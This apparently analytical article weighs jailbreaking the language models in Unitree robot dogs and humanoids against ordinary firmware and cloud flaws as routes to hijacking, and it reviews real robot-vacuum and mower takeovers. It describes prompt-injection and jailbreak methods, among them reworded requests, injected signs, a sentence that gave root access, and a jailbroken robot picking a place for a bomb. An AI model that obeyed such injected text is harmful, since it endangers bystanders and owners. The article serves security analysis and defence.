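| Limit the agent to a fixed menu with checked settings | Root access through the model's answers, however the attacker worded the request | Talk the model into harmful use of the menu |
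| Run the agent without root privileges | Immediate control of the whole computer | Run commands with limited rights and look for a second flaw |
| Close the cloud flaw | The internet attack that the team described | Talk to the robot in person |

Training the model to resist prompt injections would have been the least dependable fix. In another talk that day, Mike Perry presented HostileShop, a tool that uses language models to write prompt injections and can adapt them when the target model changes. Unitree would have had to keep up with such tools, and it might not have controlled the training, because the model came from OpenAI.

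Even if root privileges had been removed, an intruder with limited rights on the G1's computer might still have been able to spy on the robot's surroundings, and perhaps send it movement commands, because its internal messages are unencrypted.

A fixed menu would have been the best of these repairs because it doesn't depend on predicting what an attacker will say. Unitree could have built one without solving any open research problem, and the Go2 already had a list of functions to start from. The root access therefore seems to be more the fault of the design than of the model. But if the menu includes movements that can hurt people, the robot still needs good judgement about when to use them, or limits outside the model that prevent the harm.

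None of these repairs would have stopped the radio attack. Xu told Qiao that makers need to protect models, systems and hardware together, because attackers tend to break in at the weakest point. In Xinmin Weekly, Xiao proposed an emergency stop that makes an out-of-control robot collapse on the spot. This could limit the harm from any of these attacks, but it would have to cut power to the motors directly, since an intruder with root access could probably disable a software-based stop.

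## Which route costs an attacker less?

A consumer robot's weakest point depends on what attackers can already reach and how many robots they want to hijack. An attack that takes a minute to carry out may have taken months to find, and someone other than the attacker may have found it.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

An attacker's effort has three parts. Discovery is finding an attack and making it reliable. Access is reaching a particular robot, for instance by walking into Bluetooth range. Repetition is attacking the next robot, which takes little effort if the same attack still works.

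If it works on every robot, the average cost of hijacking n of them is

cost per robot = D/n + a

where D is the time spent on discovery and a is the time needed to reach and attack each robot. The hours in the table are invented for illustration. Discovery takes 480 hours (twelve 40-hour weeks) for an ordinary flaw and one hour for a jailbreak. Reaching and attacking each robot takes 0.1 hours, or six minutes, in every case.

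| Attack | 1 robot | 100 robots | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ordinary flaw (D = 480) | 480.1 hours | 4.9 hours each | 0.15 hours each |
| New jailbreak (D = 1) | 1.1 hours | 0.11 hours each | 0.10 hours each |
| Published attack of either kind (D close to 0) | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours each | 0.1 hours each |

Hijacking a single robot takes more than 400 times as long with the new security flaw as with the new jailbreak. The difference shrinks to about three minutes per robot when the attacker hijacks 10,000 robots.

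Publishing a working exploit brings D close to zero for later attackers, although they still have to install it and learn to use it. UniPwn has been publicly available since September 2025. Ordinary flaws therefore take less effort only for attackers who reuse published exploits, not for those who have to find new ones. Even the reusers save time only compared with someone who has to invent a jailbreak, because a published jailbreak also takes almost no effort to find. Robey and colleagues, for example, printed examples of their prompts.

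Once both kinds of attack are public, the attacker's total time depends on a, the time spent per robot, which can differ greatly between them. Suppose it takes half an hour to get close enough to each robot to talk to it, while an attack through the maker's cloud takes 36 seconds per robot. Then even a new ordinary flaw that took 480 hours to find would require less total time than a new jailbreak after about 980 robots. A worm would also lower a, because infected robots would reach others without the attacker's help.

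Fixing a flaw limits how many robots an attacker can spread the discovery time across. If Unitree closed a flaw after an attacker had used it on 20 robots, the attacker would have spent an average of 24.1 hours per robot, including the 480 hours of discovery. A model update can also block a particular jailbreak, but finding a replacement takes only another hour in this example.

Official ratings give only a rough idea of how easily an attack can be repeated. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judges whether attackers could automate the use of a flaw. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, lists CISA's answer as "yes" for the UniPwn flaw in the hotspot restart and "no" for the almost identical flaw in joining a Wi-Fi network. Both flaws require someone to get within Bluetooth range of the first robot, which could justify a "no" for both but doesn't explain the different ratings.

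### How long researchers have taken

The 480 hours roughly match the three months Laflamme spent on the G1, if he worked on it full-time. He developed two attacks in that time, and one relied on a flaw from the other, so it is hard to say how long each took. He also had some help from earlier research. Paganini notes that other researchers had already broken the firmware encryption, and that the memory error Laflamme exploited is of a type known for decades.

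Finding a flaw like this can also be expensive. Paganini puts the robot's price at $20,000. Unitree's total reward of $5,000 would come to about $10 an hour for 480 hours of work. Someone who wanted to hijack one neighbour's humanoid would have little reason to spend this much time and money.

RoboPAIR needs at most ten rounds to write a jailbreak. Each round calls four language models once, so a search makes at most 40 calls. On the Dolphins driving model, Robey and colleagues found that the first prompt usually worked. One search probably takes less than an hour, not counting the physical tests, which the researchers ran on a Go2 borrowed from another laboratory.

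But the ten rounds were spent running a finished tool, while the three months were spent on original research. Robey and colleagues first had to build RoboPAIR and get the Go2 to recite its system prompt, which took repeated requests. It would be fairer to compare one run of RoboPAIR with one run of UniPwn.

The reworded request is better evidence that new jailbreaks are easy to find. It needs no special tool, an attacker could think of it within minutes, and it almost always worked on the Go2. Jailbreaks that produce ready-made movements are this easy to find, but the sentence that gave DARKNAVY's researchers root access on the G1 may have taken much longer to develop, because they presumably had to learn how the robot's software handled the model's answers.

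### AI agents that look for flaws

Language models are also making ordinary flaws faster to find. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported on tests in which CAI, Alias Robotics' AI security tool, examined a Hookii robot lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. Starting with only each product's name, CAI looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and tried to build working attacks. A human operator guided it and intervened when tests reached the makers' cloud systems. CAI helped find 38 flaws in a total of about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts.

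The times are approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. An independent team tested the exoskeleton without CAI and got similar results in about five hours, so it is hard to accept the paper's claim that finding such flaws would previously have taken months. The paper also says that anyone with access to tools like CAI can now do this work, but its authors include Laflamme and other security specialists, so the tests don't show what a beginner could achieve.

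The three robots were also easy targets. Any device on the lawnmower's network could get root access to it without a password, and the window cleaner accepted motor commands from any Bluetooth device in range. The G1's defences were much harder to get past. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI made their assessments three to five times faster. With the same speedup, a 480-hour project would still take 96 to 160 hours, far longer than finding a jailbreak.

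AI may do more to speed up the step from a published description to a working attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced exploits for published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. D could then be low for an attacker even if the discoverer withheld the program. They also cite Google's Big Sleep agent, which in 2024 found an unknown flaw in the widely used database SQLite that 150 processor-hours of conventional automated testing had missed. Both results come from models older than those available in late 2026, so they probably understate what attackers can now do.

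*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found a serious flaw while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras and turned on their microphones, but he reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site.

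Azdoufal was already an engineer, and Lichtenberg doesn't say how long he would have taken without the assistant. But the case shows how little effort per robot an attack can take when the fault is in a cloud service. The Hookii lawnmowers had a similar weakness. One set of credentials worked across the fleet, and CAI found 267 connected machines it could have sent commands to. Even if all seven hours of testing had gone into the lawnmower, finding the weakness would have taken about a minute and a half per machine.

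### What each attacker can reach

Even an easy attack is useless to someone who can't get into the position it requires. The table lists the routes that researchers have demonstrated or reported from each position, including some that makers have since closed.

| Attacker's position | Ordinary flaws | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, or someone with the owner's app | The app's own controls, and a Go2 flaw that runs altered programs as root | Jailbreak through the app or by voice |
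| Bystander within earshot | The radio attacks below, with the right equipment | Spoken jailbreak or injection, if the robot listens to strangers |
| Person in radio range | UniPwn, UniBLEed's Bluetooth attack and the G1's radio remote | None without another way to send the model words |
| User of the same network | The Go2's default password, and flaws in the Go2's and G1's internal messaging | None without an ordinary flaw that reaches the chat function |
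| Remote stranger | Faults in the maker's cloud | None without a cloud flaw or text that the robot reads online |
| Author of text the robot reads | None reported | Indirect prompt injection |

Anyone close enough to talk to a robot is normally also within Bluetooth range, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite as up to about 70 metres for the window cleaner's module. A bystander with a laptop can therefore choose between a spoken jailbreak and a radio attack, which nobody would hear. The jailbreak takes no equipment or technical skill, so it is the only option for a bystander without a laptop. However, it requires a robot with a voice function and a working internet connection, and Robey and colleagues did not test it with a stranger.

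VulnCheck rates the Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU as highly complex, but an attacker in radio range needs no privileges and no action from the owner. Once someone has written the attack program, other attackers only have to run it. Unitree's cloud fix of July 2026 has since made a stranger's G1 harder to attack.

Getting onto a robot's network can be easy, because visitors often get the Wi-Fi password. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* describes a flaw in firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and in 1.1.11 on the Edu. A person on the network can send the Go2 a Python program through its internal messaging system without logging in. The robot saves the program and links it to a control, but the program runs only after a user does something, presumably pressing that control. The G1 EDU's network flaw is easier to exploit because it doesn't require the owner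 to do anything.

A remote stranger can't talk to a robot in someone else's home, so a jailbreak alone is no use to them. DARKNAVY's injection needed a cloud flaw to work over the internet. Cloud flaws can also greatly reduce the effort an attack takes, because the attacker never has to travel, but a maker can fix them for every robot at once.

The last position in the table is the only one that depends entirely on the language model. An attacker who puts up a sign doesn't need to be there when the robot arrives, and one sign can affect every robot that reads it. Suppose an attacker spends an hour writing and putting up a sign, 50 robots read it, and 60% obey. The attacker has then hijacked 30 robots with two minutes of work each. The 60% is within the range that Samarakoon and colleagues measured for their most convincing notes, but they didn't test consumer robots. Few places have 50 consumer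 robots passing by.

### Why an owner gains little from a jailbreak

Someone with the owner's app can already make the robot walk, turn and transmit video. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an analysis from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, reports that Unitree's Explore app for the G1 also shows the robot's live status, temperatures and alarms, and lets users calibrate its joints. Jailbreaking the Go2's language model produces calls to a set of movements, most of which the app can trigger directly.

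A developer kit, the software that lets buyers run their own programs on the robot, makes a jailbreak even less useful because the kit's commands bypass the language model that might refuse them.

The best counterargument is that the model can also make decisions for the attacker. When Robey and colleagues told the jailbroken Jackal to find a place to plant a bomb, it consulted its map, inspected an area with people in it and chose a spot near a person working at a desk. An owner who wanted a robot to do this unattended would need a planner, and jailbreaking the built-in one might save time. But a user with a developer kit could connect the robot to an open model with its refusals disabled, like the one Huang, Yang and colleagues used to prepare the Blindfold attack. The jailbreak would therefore save some programming but add no new capability.

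An owner might also want to get around the maker's limits. According to the CCC page on DARKNAVY's Hamburg talk, the researchers unlocked movements that Unitree's firmware forbids on consumer models such as the G1 AIR. They analysed and altered the robot's programs to do this, without using the language model. Their injection attack could have been a useful shortcut for an owner, because it led to root access that the app doesn't provide.

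Owners have other ways to get root access, though. The Hacker News reported that G1 owners could still recover the key that the Bluetooth attack needs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) describes how the Go2's Android app stores the owner's programs and sends their Python code to the robot, which runs it without checking whether anyone has altered it. The owner can alter a program and run it, but an outsider would have to tamper with it and then get the owner to run it.

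## Which route gives fuller control of the robot?

Root access lets someone change the robot's own programs, which is why owners who already have the app still look for it and why a hijacker would want it. The table compares root access with two routes that give less control: a jailbreak that stays within the language model's permitted commands, and taking over the owner's account. "Shown" means researchers did it with a real robot, "reported" means they described it without publishing a demonstration, and "expected" marks an inference.

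| Aim | Jailbreak on a Go2 | Owner's account for a Go2 | Root access on a Go2 or G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the robot | Ready-made movements (shown) | The app's controls (expected) | Movements the maker had locked (shown) |
| Watch and listen | Photographs, with a report of any people in them (shown) | Live video (expected) | Live camera video (reported), sound (expected) |
| Switch off safeguards | Obstacle avoidance (shown) | Whatever the app can switch off (expected) | Locks in the motion software (shown) |
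| Survive a restart | No command for it | Yes, because the account is on Unitree's server (expected) | Program that stays on the robot (shown) |
| Lock out the owner | No command for it | Removal of the owner's registration (reported) | Changed passwords, blocked updates (reported) |
| Reach other devices | Web searches only | None known | Contact with outside servers (shown) |
| Infect other robots | No command for it | None known | One G1 to another in the same room (shown) |

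Root access gives the most control in nearly every respect, though taking over the owner's account may be a better way to lock the owner out. Account takeover leaves nothing on the robot to find, and installing new firmware won't restore the account. An intruder with root access can change the robot's passwords, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out, but the owner of a Go2 could rewrite the firmware through the same unprotected USB port that an attacker might use.

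The best evidence that an intruder's program can stay on the robot comes from the Go2 Air. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes planting a program with a colleague, Ruikai, and tying it to a button on the hand controller. The program ran as root whenever someone pressed the button, so an unsuspecting owner could trigger it repeatedly. Unitree told them that firmware 1.1.13 contained patches. Laflamme expects one of the two flaws to remain on the Edu version, whose buyers need to run their own programs.

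How long an intruder's changes last also depends on the computer's design. According to Boston Dynamics' *CORE I/O Documentation*, Spot's add-on computer keeps its system files on a read-only part of the storage and puts applications and data elsewhere. This makes the system files harder to alter, but an intruder could still store a malicious application in the writable part.

The evidence for attacks on other devices is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches describes moving from the G1 to other machines on its network and hiding in the robot's start-up scripts, but his test with the security tool CAI did not break into any other machine.

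### The ceiling on a jailbreak

The Go2's language model chooses from 24 functions, and a jailbreak can make it call any of them, including the one that turns off obstacle avoidance. But as long as Unitree's software runs only those functions, no jailbreak can move one knee joint independently or install a program. The G1's software evidently also ran system commands, which is how one sentence could lead to root access.

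This ceiling limits what an attacker can order, but the permitted orders can still be unsafe. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real G1 collide during its tasks using only requests that an ordinary user could make. They targeted the safety filter, a program between the robot's planner and its motors that checks each movement just before the robot makes it. If a movement would break a safety rule, the filter substitutes the closest movement that obeys the rule.

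One of the filters they tested, the Safe Set Algorithm, works roughly like this:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to dφ/dt ≤ −η whenever φ > 0

Here u_ref is the planned movement and u is the movement the filter sends to the motors. The safety index φ rises above zero when the robot gets closer to an obstacle than the rule allows, and η sets how fast φ must then fall. If φ is below zero, the filter sends u_ref to the motors unchanged.

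The calculation covers only the present moment. A robot can move away from one obstacle exactly as required and end up in a posture from which it can't avoid the next one. The right value of η also varies with the room and the task, and Bao and colleagues say there is no general method for finding it.

The program SIREN searches for an extra errand that leads the robot into such a posture. For example, a hospital robot might normally deliver medicine safely but fail if a visitor first asks it to fetch a glass of water. SIREN found successful attacks on all seven filters tested. The paper says in one place that SIREN found 1.86 times as many attacks as a simpler search, and in another that it found three times as many.

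An attacker would need to know the robot's surroundings and current task, and the robot would have to take requests from several people. As with the reworded requests on the Go2, the requests would contain nothing for a model to refuse.

### What can still limit an intruder with root access

Root access usually removes the limits on what an intruder can make a robot do. The menu of functions, the safety filter and the maker's locks are all programs, and an intruder with root access to a computer can stop or rewrite the programs on it. But a robot may have more than one computer, and root access to one doesn't necessarily give control of the others.

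The G1 Edu has two computers. According to the distributor Weston Robot, one handles motion control and is closed to users, while the other is for developers' own programs. In Mayoral-Vilches's list of the G1's programs, the main motion controller runs alongside the chatbot, voice and Bluetooth services. UniPwn and UniBLEed came in through some of those services, so they gave root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement.

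An intruder who reached only the developers' computer would not have root access to the motion computer, but could still move the robot. Robonomics' *The First Two Weeks of Working with the Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* describes how engineers at a robotics lab legitimately connected to the developers' computer and used Unitree's software library to make the robot walk and sit. *unitree g1*, a guide from a robotics wiki, describes a call in the same library that switches off Unitree's motion controller and opens every joint to direct commands. Having two computers would offer more protection if the motion computer checked who was sending the commands.

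The Go2's joints have their own control boards, and Huang and colleagues include a low-level motor controller in their diagram of the robot. Such a controller could reject a command for too much force or speed, even from a program with root access. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, recommends checks of this kind, along with hardware interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous actions. These protections help only if the intruder can't change them too. Huang and colleagues reported no findings about the motor controllers, so it is unclear what limits the Go2's boards enforce.

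Limits that protect the machine may not protect people. A robot needs strong, fast legs to walk and recover its balance, so a force limit that allows those movements would probably also allow a kick. The robot arm in the Blindfold tests carried out most of its harmful instructions with its built-in limits switched on.

### Permission and competence

Root access lets an attacker run their own programs on the robot's computer. To use the robot for something, the attacker also needs a way to turn an aim into movements that achieve it.

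An intruder who switches off the G1's standard motion controller can command every joint directly but loses the software that kept the robot on its feet. According to *unitree g1*, the robot goes limp when a program does this, and the guide recommends supporting it first.

Even legitimate owners need time to learn to control their robots. Robonomics had at least five engineers with master's degrees in robotics working on its G1. After two weeks, they could make it walk and sit by running scripts that used Unitree's ready-made commands. They spent part of that time setting up remote connections and fixing a bug in the software library.

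Attackers could use other people's research to give a hijacked robot physical skills. In *KungfuBot*, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained control programs to imitate highly dynamic movements. They made example motions physically possible, adapted them to the robot's body, and trained a program to follow them, adjusting the error tolerance as the program improved. The programs ran on a real G1. An intruder with root access could presumably install such a program, which wouldn't need a language model.

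A program that can make a robot kick still can't make it find a particular person or carry a cup into another room. Those tasks require the robot to interpret its camera images, choose a series of steps, and change the plan when something is in the way. A language model can do some of this, as when the jailbroken Jackal chose a spot for a bomb by itself.

### DARKNAVY's changes to the G1's motion software

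DARKNAVY's researchers had to do a good deal of work to change how a G1 moved. Unitree uses software to block certain complex movements on the robot's cheaper Air version. Xuangan Xiao led the part of the project that removed these restrictions.

Unitree had disguised the motion software to stop people from studying it. heise's *39C3*, which covers the Hamburg talk, reports that the team found a virtual machine inside it, a program that imitates a processor. Its only purpose was to hide how the software worked. It used about 80 instructions of its own, which standard analysis tools can't interpret, so the researchers had to work out what they meant.

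After two weeks of intensive work, Qu and colleagues could read the hidden code and alter the firmware. They write in their abstract that they patched "decision points", presumably places where the software checked whether a movement was allowed on that model of robot. If so, the Air was already capable of some locked movements, and only these checks blocked them.

heise adds that the team "taught" the robot dangerous movements, including the punches it threw at a test dummy on a codeword. The report doesn't explain whether the punches were a locked movement, an edited one or something new. Whichever it was, the skill came from the motion software and the researchers' changes to it. A language model wasn't necessary for the codeword either, since a simple program can listen for one word.

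The two weeks went into understanding the software, which only has to be done once. Someone with root access could probably copy the changes to another G1 with the same firmware in minutes. But the punch was a prepared routine triggered by a codeword, and heise doesn't report that the robot searched for the dummy or chose it as a target. An attacker who wanted a G1 to pick out one person in a crowd would still have most of the work to do.

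### Does an intruder need the robot's own language model?

A jailbreak gives the attacker a planner that already works with the robot. This is an advantage over root access only if someone with root access can't easily get a planner another way.

The simplest substitute is a human driver. Researchers have shown that a hijacker can drive a humanoid robot, since DARKNAVY steered a G1 through its radio remote and Qu made a humanoid rush at a reporter. Neither attack is known to have used root access. A driver in another building would also need video from the robot's camera, which DARKNAVY reports getting through root access. It is a modest inference that a hijacker could combine the driving with the live video.

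A remote operator can control a robot with a motion-capture suit instead of a joystick. Notebookcheck describes a G1 copying its trainer's movements in real time while he wore one. The robot missed a turn and also kicked him, so the copying was far from precise even with a willing operator. A hijacker could try the same method, but each robot would need its own driver, so it would be practical for one robot but not for a thousand infected robots acting at once.

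An intruder could install a different planner on an unattended robot, but researchers have demonstrated only parts of this. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran CAI, which relies on a language model, on the G1's own processor but did not use it to move the robot. Robey and colleagues connected GPT-4o to the Jackal. Neither group installed a new planner on a hijacked humanoid.

It would probably be easy to make such a planner call the G1's ready-made movements, because Unitree's software library already lets programs call them. Getting the robot to handle objects would be harder. The Blindfold robot arm failed to carry out some of its plans even though the researchers had told it where every object was.

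An intruder with root access could also use the model that came with the robot. This is an inference too, since DARKNAVY went in the opposite direction, from the model to root access. The intruder could presumably send the model text without speaking aloud, and change its standing instructions if they are stored on the robot. But the Go2 and G1 use models on outside servers, which root access on the robot doesn't reach, so the intruder couldn't remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests and might need a jailbreak to get around it. On the Go2, leaving the harmful purpose out of a request was nearly always enough to avoid a refusal.

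Jailbreaks would have a more lasting advantage on robots whose own models control their bodies much better than anything an intruder could install. This could happen with vision-language-action models, which may be trained for one type of robot. An intruder who wanted to use such a model's skills would have to jailbreak it if it ran on the maker's servers. If it ran on the robot, an intruder with root access might be able to copy it or retrain it to stop refusing.

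## Have robots been hijacked outside demonstrations?

As of late 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously hijacking a legged or humanoid robot, through either a jailbreak or an ordinary security flaw. Researchers carried out all the confirmed takeovers of Unitree robots.

Unitree's account of the Go1 tunnel may be an exception. The company said in 2025 that hackers had used a stolen key to change data and programs on customers' robots. No owner is known to have reported such an attack, and it is unclear whether Unitree meant criminals or the researchers who had just disclosed the tunnel.

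When UniPwn appeared in September 2025, TechRadar judged a robot-to-robot infection unlikely outside the laboratory. More than a year later, nobody has reported one.

### Robots that misbehaved without a hijacker

Police in Cologne, Germany, are investigating the most serious recent case involving a humanoid. On the weekend of 10–11 October 2026, a robot about 1.2 metres tall allegedly touched a 16-year-old girl sexually outside a fast-food restaurant. According to Geo News' *German police seize robot after it allegedly sexually assaults a 16-year-old girl* (2026), the robot's 16-year-old owner and his 19-year-old companion livestreamed the incident, and neither faced charges as of 14 October. The tabloid RadarOnline's *German Teen Allegedly Sexually Assaulted By Remote-Controlled Robot* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree R1 Air.

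These reports give no indication that the two hacked the robot or jailbroke a language model. If the allegations are true, an owner misused his own robot with the controls he already had.

Police seized the robot and both phones, and videos of the incident were online. The police still had to work out whether someone had steered the robot live or it had repeated programmed movements, according to 444's *Lefoglalt a német rendőrség egy robotot* (2026), a Hungarian news report. People could therefore easily mistake a stranger's hijacking for a malfunction or for something the owner did.

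Violent behavior by a robot can also be mistaken for a hijacking. In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing reportedly lost contact with its remote control and thrashed about on the floor while staff tried to stop it. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes this to a technical malfunction. In a video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a humanoid kicks and punches at a customer who has pushed it. Newsbeast's Greek-language report *Ρομπότ επιτέθηκε σε άνδρα που το έσπρωξε* says it is unclear whether the attack was real or staged for publicity. Neither report mentions a hijacker.

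### What the official records show

The US agency CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attacks count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract intruders), but scanning for vulnerable systems, security research and proofs of concept do not.

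Neither the Go1 tunnel nor the two UniBLEed flaws were in the catalog when trackers checked in August 2026. Their absence is weak evidence that nobody has exploited them, because they might not meet the third condition for listing. OpenCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025) lists no fix from Unitree, and The Hacker News could not verify a fixed firmware version for UniBLEed when Laflamme disclosed it. But CISA accepts removing a product from government networks as a remedy if no update is possible, so a missing fix doesn't always keep a flaw out. A jailbreak without a CVE number can't be listed, however often people use it.

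CISA also labels individual flaws according to whether it knows of active exploitation, only a public proof of concept ("poc"), or neither. The Go1 tunnel has the "poc" label, as do both of UniPwn's Wi-Fi faults, one in GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025) and the other in Exploit Intel's *CVE 2025 60017* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) shows the same label for the Go2 flaw that lets someone on the robot's network plant a program.

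These labels are less informative because they mainly reflect what CISA knew in the first few days. CISA labelled the Go1 tunnel on the day its CVE entry appeared, the Go2 flaw a day after publication and the first UniPwn fault after four days. The records show no later revision.

A third indicator, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that any attempt to exploit a flaw will be observed in the next 30 days, according to security guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. The table gives estimates for five Unitree flaws, taken on different days in 2026. The Go2 estimate is from Exploit Intel's *CVE 2026 27509* (2026).

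| Flaw | Chance of an attempt within 30 days | Share of scored flaws with a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, joining a Wi-Fi network | 2.7% | 86% |
| UniPwn, restarting the hotspot | 1.1% | 62% |
| Go1 cloud tunnel | Under 1% | Not given |
| Go2, program planted over the network | 0.48% | 38% |
| UniBLEed, Bluetooth attack | 0.35% | 27% |

Small monthly chances add up. If the 2.7% estimate stayed the same and each 30-day period were independent, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be

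1 − (1 − 0.027)^(365/30) ≈ 28%

The same calculation gives about 4% for the UniBLEed Bluetooth attack, using the 0.35% estimate listed in TridentStack's *CVE & CISA-KEV Catalog* (2026). These are the chances of an attempt against at least one such robot anywhere in the world, so the risk to a particular owner is much lower.

EPSS may also be poor at detecting attacks on robots. Asimily's *EPSS and Its Role in Vulnerability Management Risk Scoring*, from a company that sells security for connected devices, warns that EPSS has limitations when applied to such devices. The EPSS data sources it lists include published exploit code, security scanners and daily observations of attacks by the firms AlienVault and Fortinet. Those firms would probably never see a Bluetooth attack in someone's home. UniPwn's relatively high estimate may partly reflect its published code rather than any interest among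 criminals. The UniBLEed estimate dates from 28 August 2026, one day after disclosure, when little data was available.

### The "active exploitation" alert

The security vendor Rescana nevertheless headlined its page on UniBLEed "Critical Active Exploitation Alert", but the page's text contradicts the headline. Rescana attributes all observed exploitation to independent researchers, reports no evidence of use by criminals or state-backed groups, and acknowledges that neither flaw is in CISA's catalog. The activity it describes is not active exploitation under CISA's definition.

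Rescana also lists "indicators of compromise", a term that normally means traces of an attack, such as the address of a server that attackers use. The list contains only links to Laflamme's write-up, a news article and a Reddit thread, which discuss the flaws and are not evidence of an attack.

Later records don't support the headline either. HOL Guard, a service that tracks security flaws, did not mark the Bluetooth flaw as known to be exploited when it checked its source on 11 October 2026. HOL Guard's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* (2026) gives the same status for the network flaw.

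### The Ecovacs takeovers of 2024

Robot vacuums provide better evidence of what attackers do, because strangers have hijacked some of them in people's homes. In May 2024, attackers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States. The AI Incident Database dates the first two cases to 24 May, when a vacuum belonging to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, shouted racial slurs while someone controlled it remotely, and another chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. On 29 May, a third shouted abuse at its owner in El Paso, Texas, until someone unplugged it. The total number of hijacked vacuums is unclear, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*.

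Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got in. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, which means trying user names and passwords stolen from other services, according to the OECD incident database entry *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). In a statement quoted by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, the company also said it had found no evidence that a breach of its own systems had exposed any logins.

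A stolen password would explain how someone entered an owner's account, but not how they got past the PIN that protected the camera and remote control. Researchers had already told Ecovacs about a weakness in the PIN system. According to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024), only the app checked the PIN, so an attacker who bypassed that check would presumably not need the PIN. The same researchers had found a Bluetooth flaw, but Android Authority considers it an unlikely cause because an attacker would have had to be near each of three homes in different states.

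The most plausible explanation is therefore a stolen password combined with the weak PIN check. Both are ordinary faults, and none of these reports mentions a language model. If Ecovacs is right about the passwords, these attacks would also be missing from CISA's catalog, because a reused password does not get a CVE number.

### Access to thousands of DJI Romo vacuums

Azdoufal's access to nearly 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums in early 2026 affected far more homes, but it was accidental. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, attributes the access to a misconfigured DJI server that accepted his credentials for other people's vacuums. He used Claude Code, a coding assistant with a language model, only as a tool and did not jailbreak a model on the vacuum.

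DJI says that it identified the fault itself in late January. According to DroneXL (2026), a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed it, shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own review unit, were still sending him data. DJI had not yet applied the first patch to all of its servers. On 23 February, Semafor wrote in *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) that DJI had reportedly fixed the problem.

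Azdoufal also found that he could view his own vacuum's camera stream without its PIN, a flaw the February patches did not fix. According to TechSpot, The Verge withheld the details of another weakness because it was so severe. None of these reports describes anyone spying on owners through the vacuums, but if someone had used the server fault to do so before Azdoufal found it, the owners might never have known.

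### A 90-kilogram mower and a journalist

Vacuums are too small to show much about the risk of injury. A May 2026 demonstration with a Yarbo robot lawnmower is closer to what a hijacked humanoid might do. Makris, who had helped discover UniPwn, was in Germany when he took control of a 90 kg mower about 10,000 kilometres away. He drove it towards Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge who had agreed to lie on the ground in front of it. Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026), a Hungarian report, quotes Hollister as saying that the mower would have climbed onto him with its blades turning if Makris hadn't stopped it in time.

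Makris said he could have entered any of about 11,000 Yarbo mowers around the world. He could also restart a mower after its owner pressed the emergency stop. To keep it stopped, the owner would have had to cut its internet connection. The faults also exposed each mower's location and its owner's email address and Wi-Fi password. Yarbo ignored Makris's first warning, but after The Verge's article it apologised and said it had temporarily disabled remote access. This was again an ordinary security failure, and Origo mentions no language model.

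### Why the lack of cases proves little

Even if legged robots are as easy to hijack as vacuums, there may be too few of them for a case to have become public. Suppose the three known Ecovacs takeovers occurred among one million vacuums in use, an invented figure. At the same rate, the 37,000 or so robot dogs and humanoids that Unitree has reportedly sold would produce an average of 0.11 known cases, with about a 90% chance of none. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't show that these robots are secure or that attackers have no interest in them.

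The known cases are also biased toward conspicuous attacks. Swenson found out because the intruder made his vacuum shout, and he said he would not have noticed silent spying. Huang and colleagues found that the owner of a Go2 cannot verify that its software is genuine, and a missing or incomplete activity log would make an intrusion even harder to discover. A spoken jailbreak might leave almost no trace on the robot, because the robot would be carrying out one of its normal commands. News coverage adds to the bias, since a robot that shouts abuse makes a better story than one whose camera someone has quietly switched on.

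Strangers have gotten into consumer robot vacuums through weak accounts and cloud services. These cases can't show that attackers prefer this route to jailbreaking, because none of the reports suggests that a language model planned the vacuums' movements, so the attackers may have had nothing to jailbreak.

### The likelier attack and the likelier injury

The best way to hijack a robot depends partly on the attacker's motive. A spy needs to use a camera or microphone unnoticed, preferably from far away, and can do so through a stolen account or a cloud flaw. An extortionist might lock owners out of their robots or threaten to publish recordings, which also requires access to accounts or software, though none of the cases above involved extortion.

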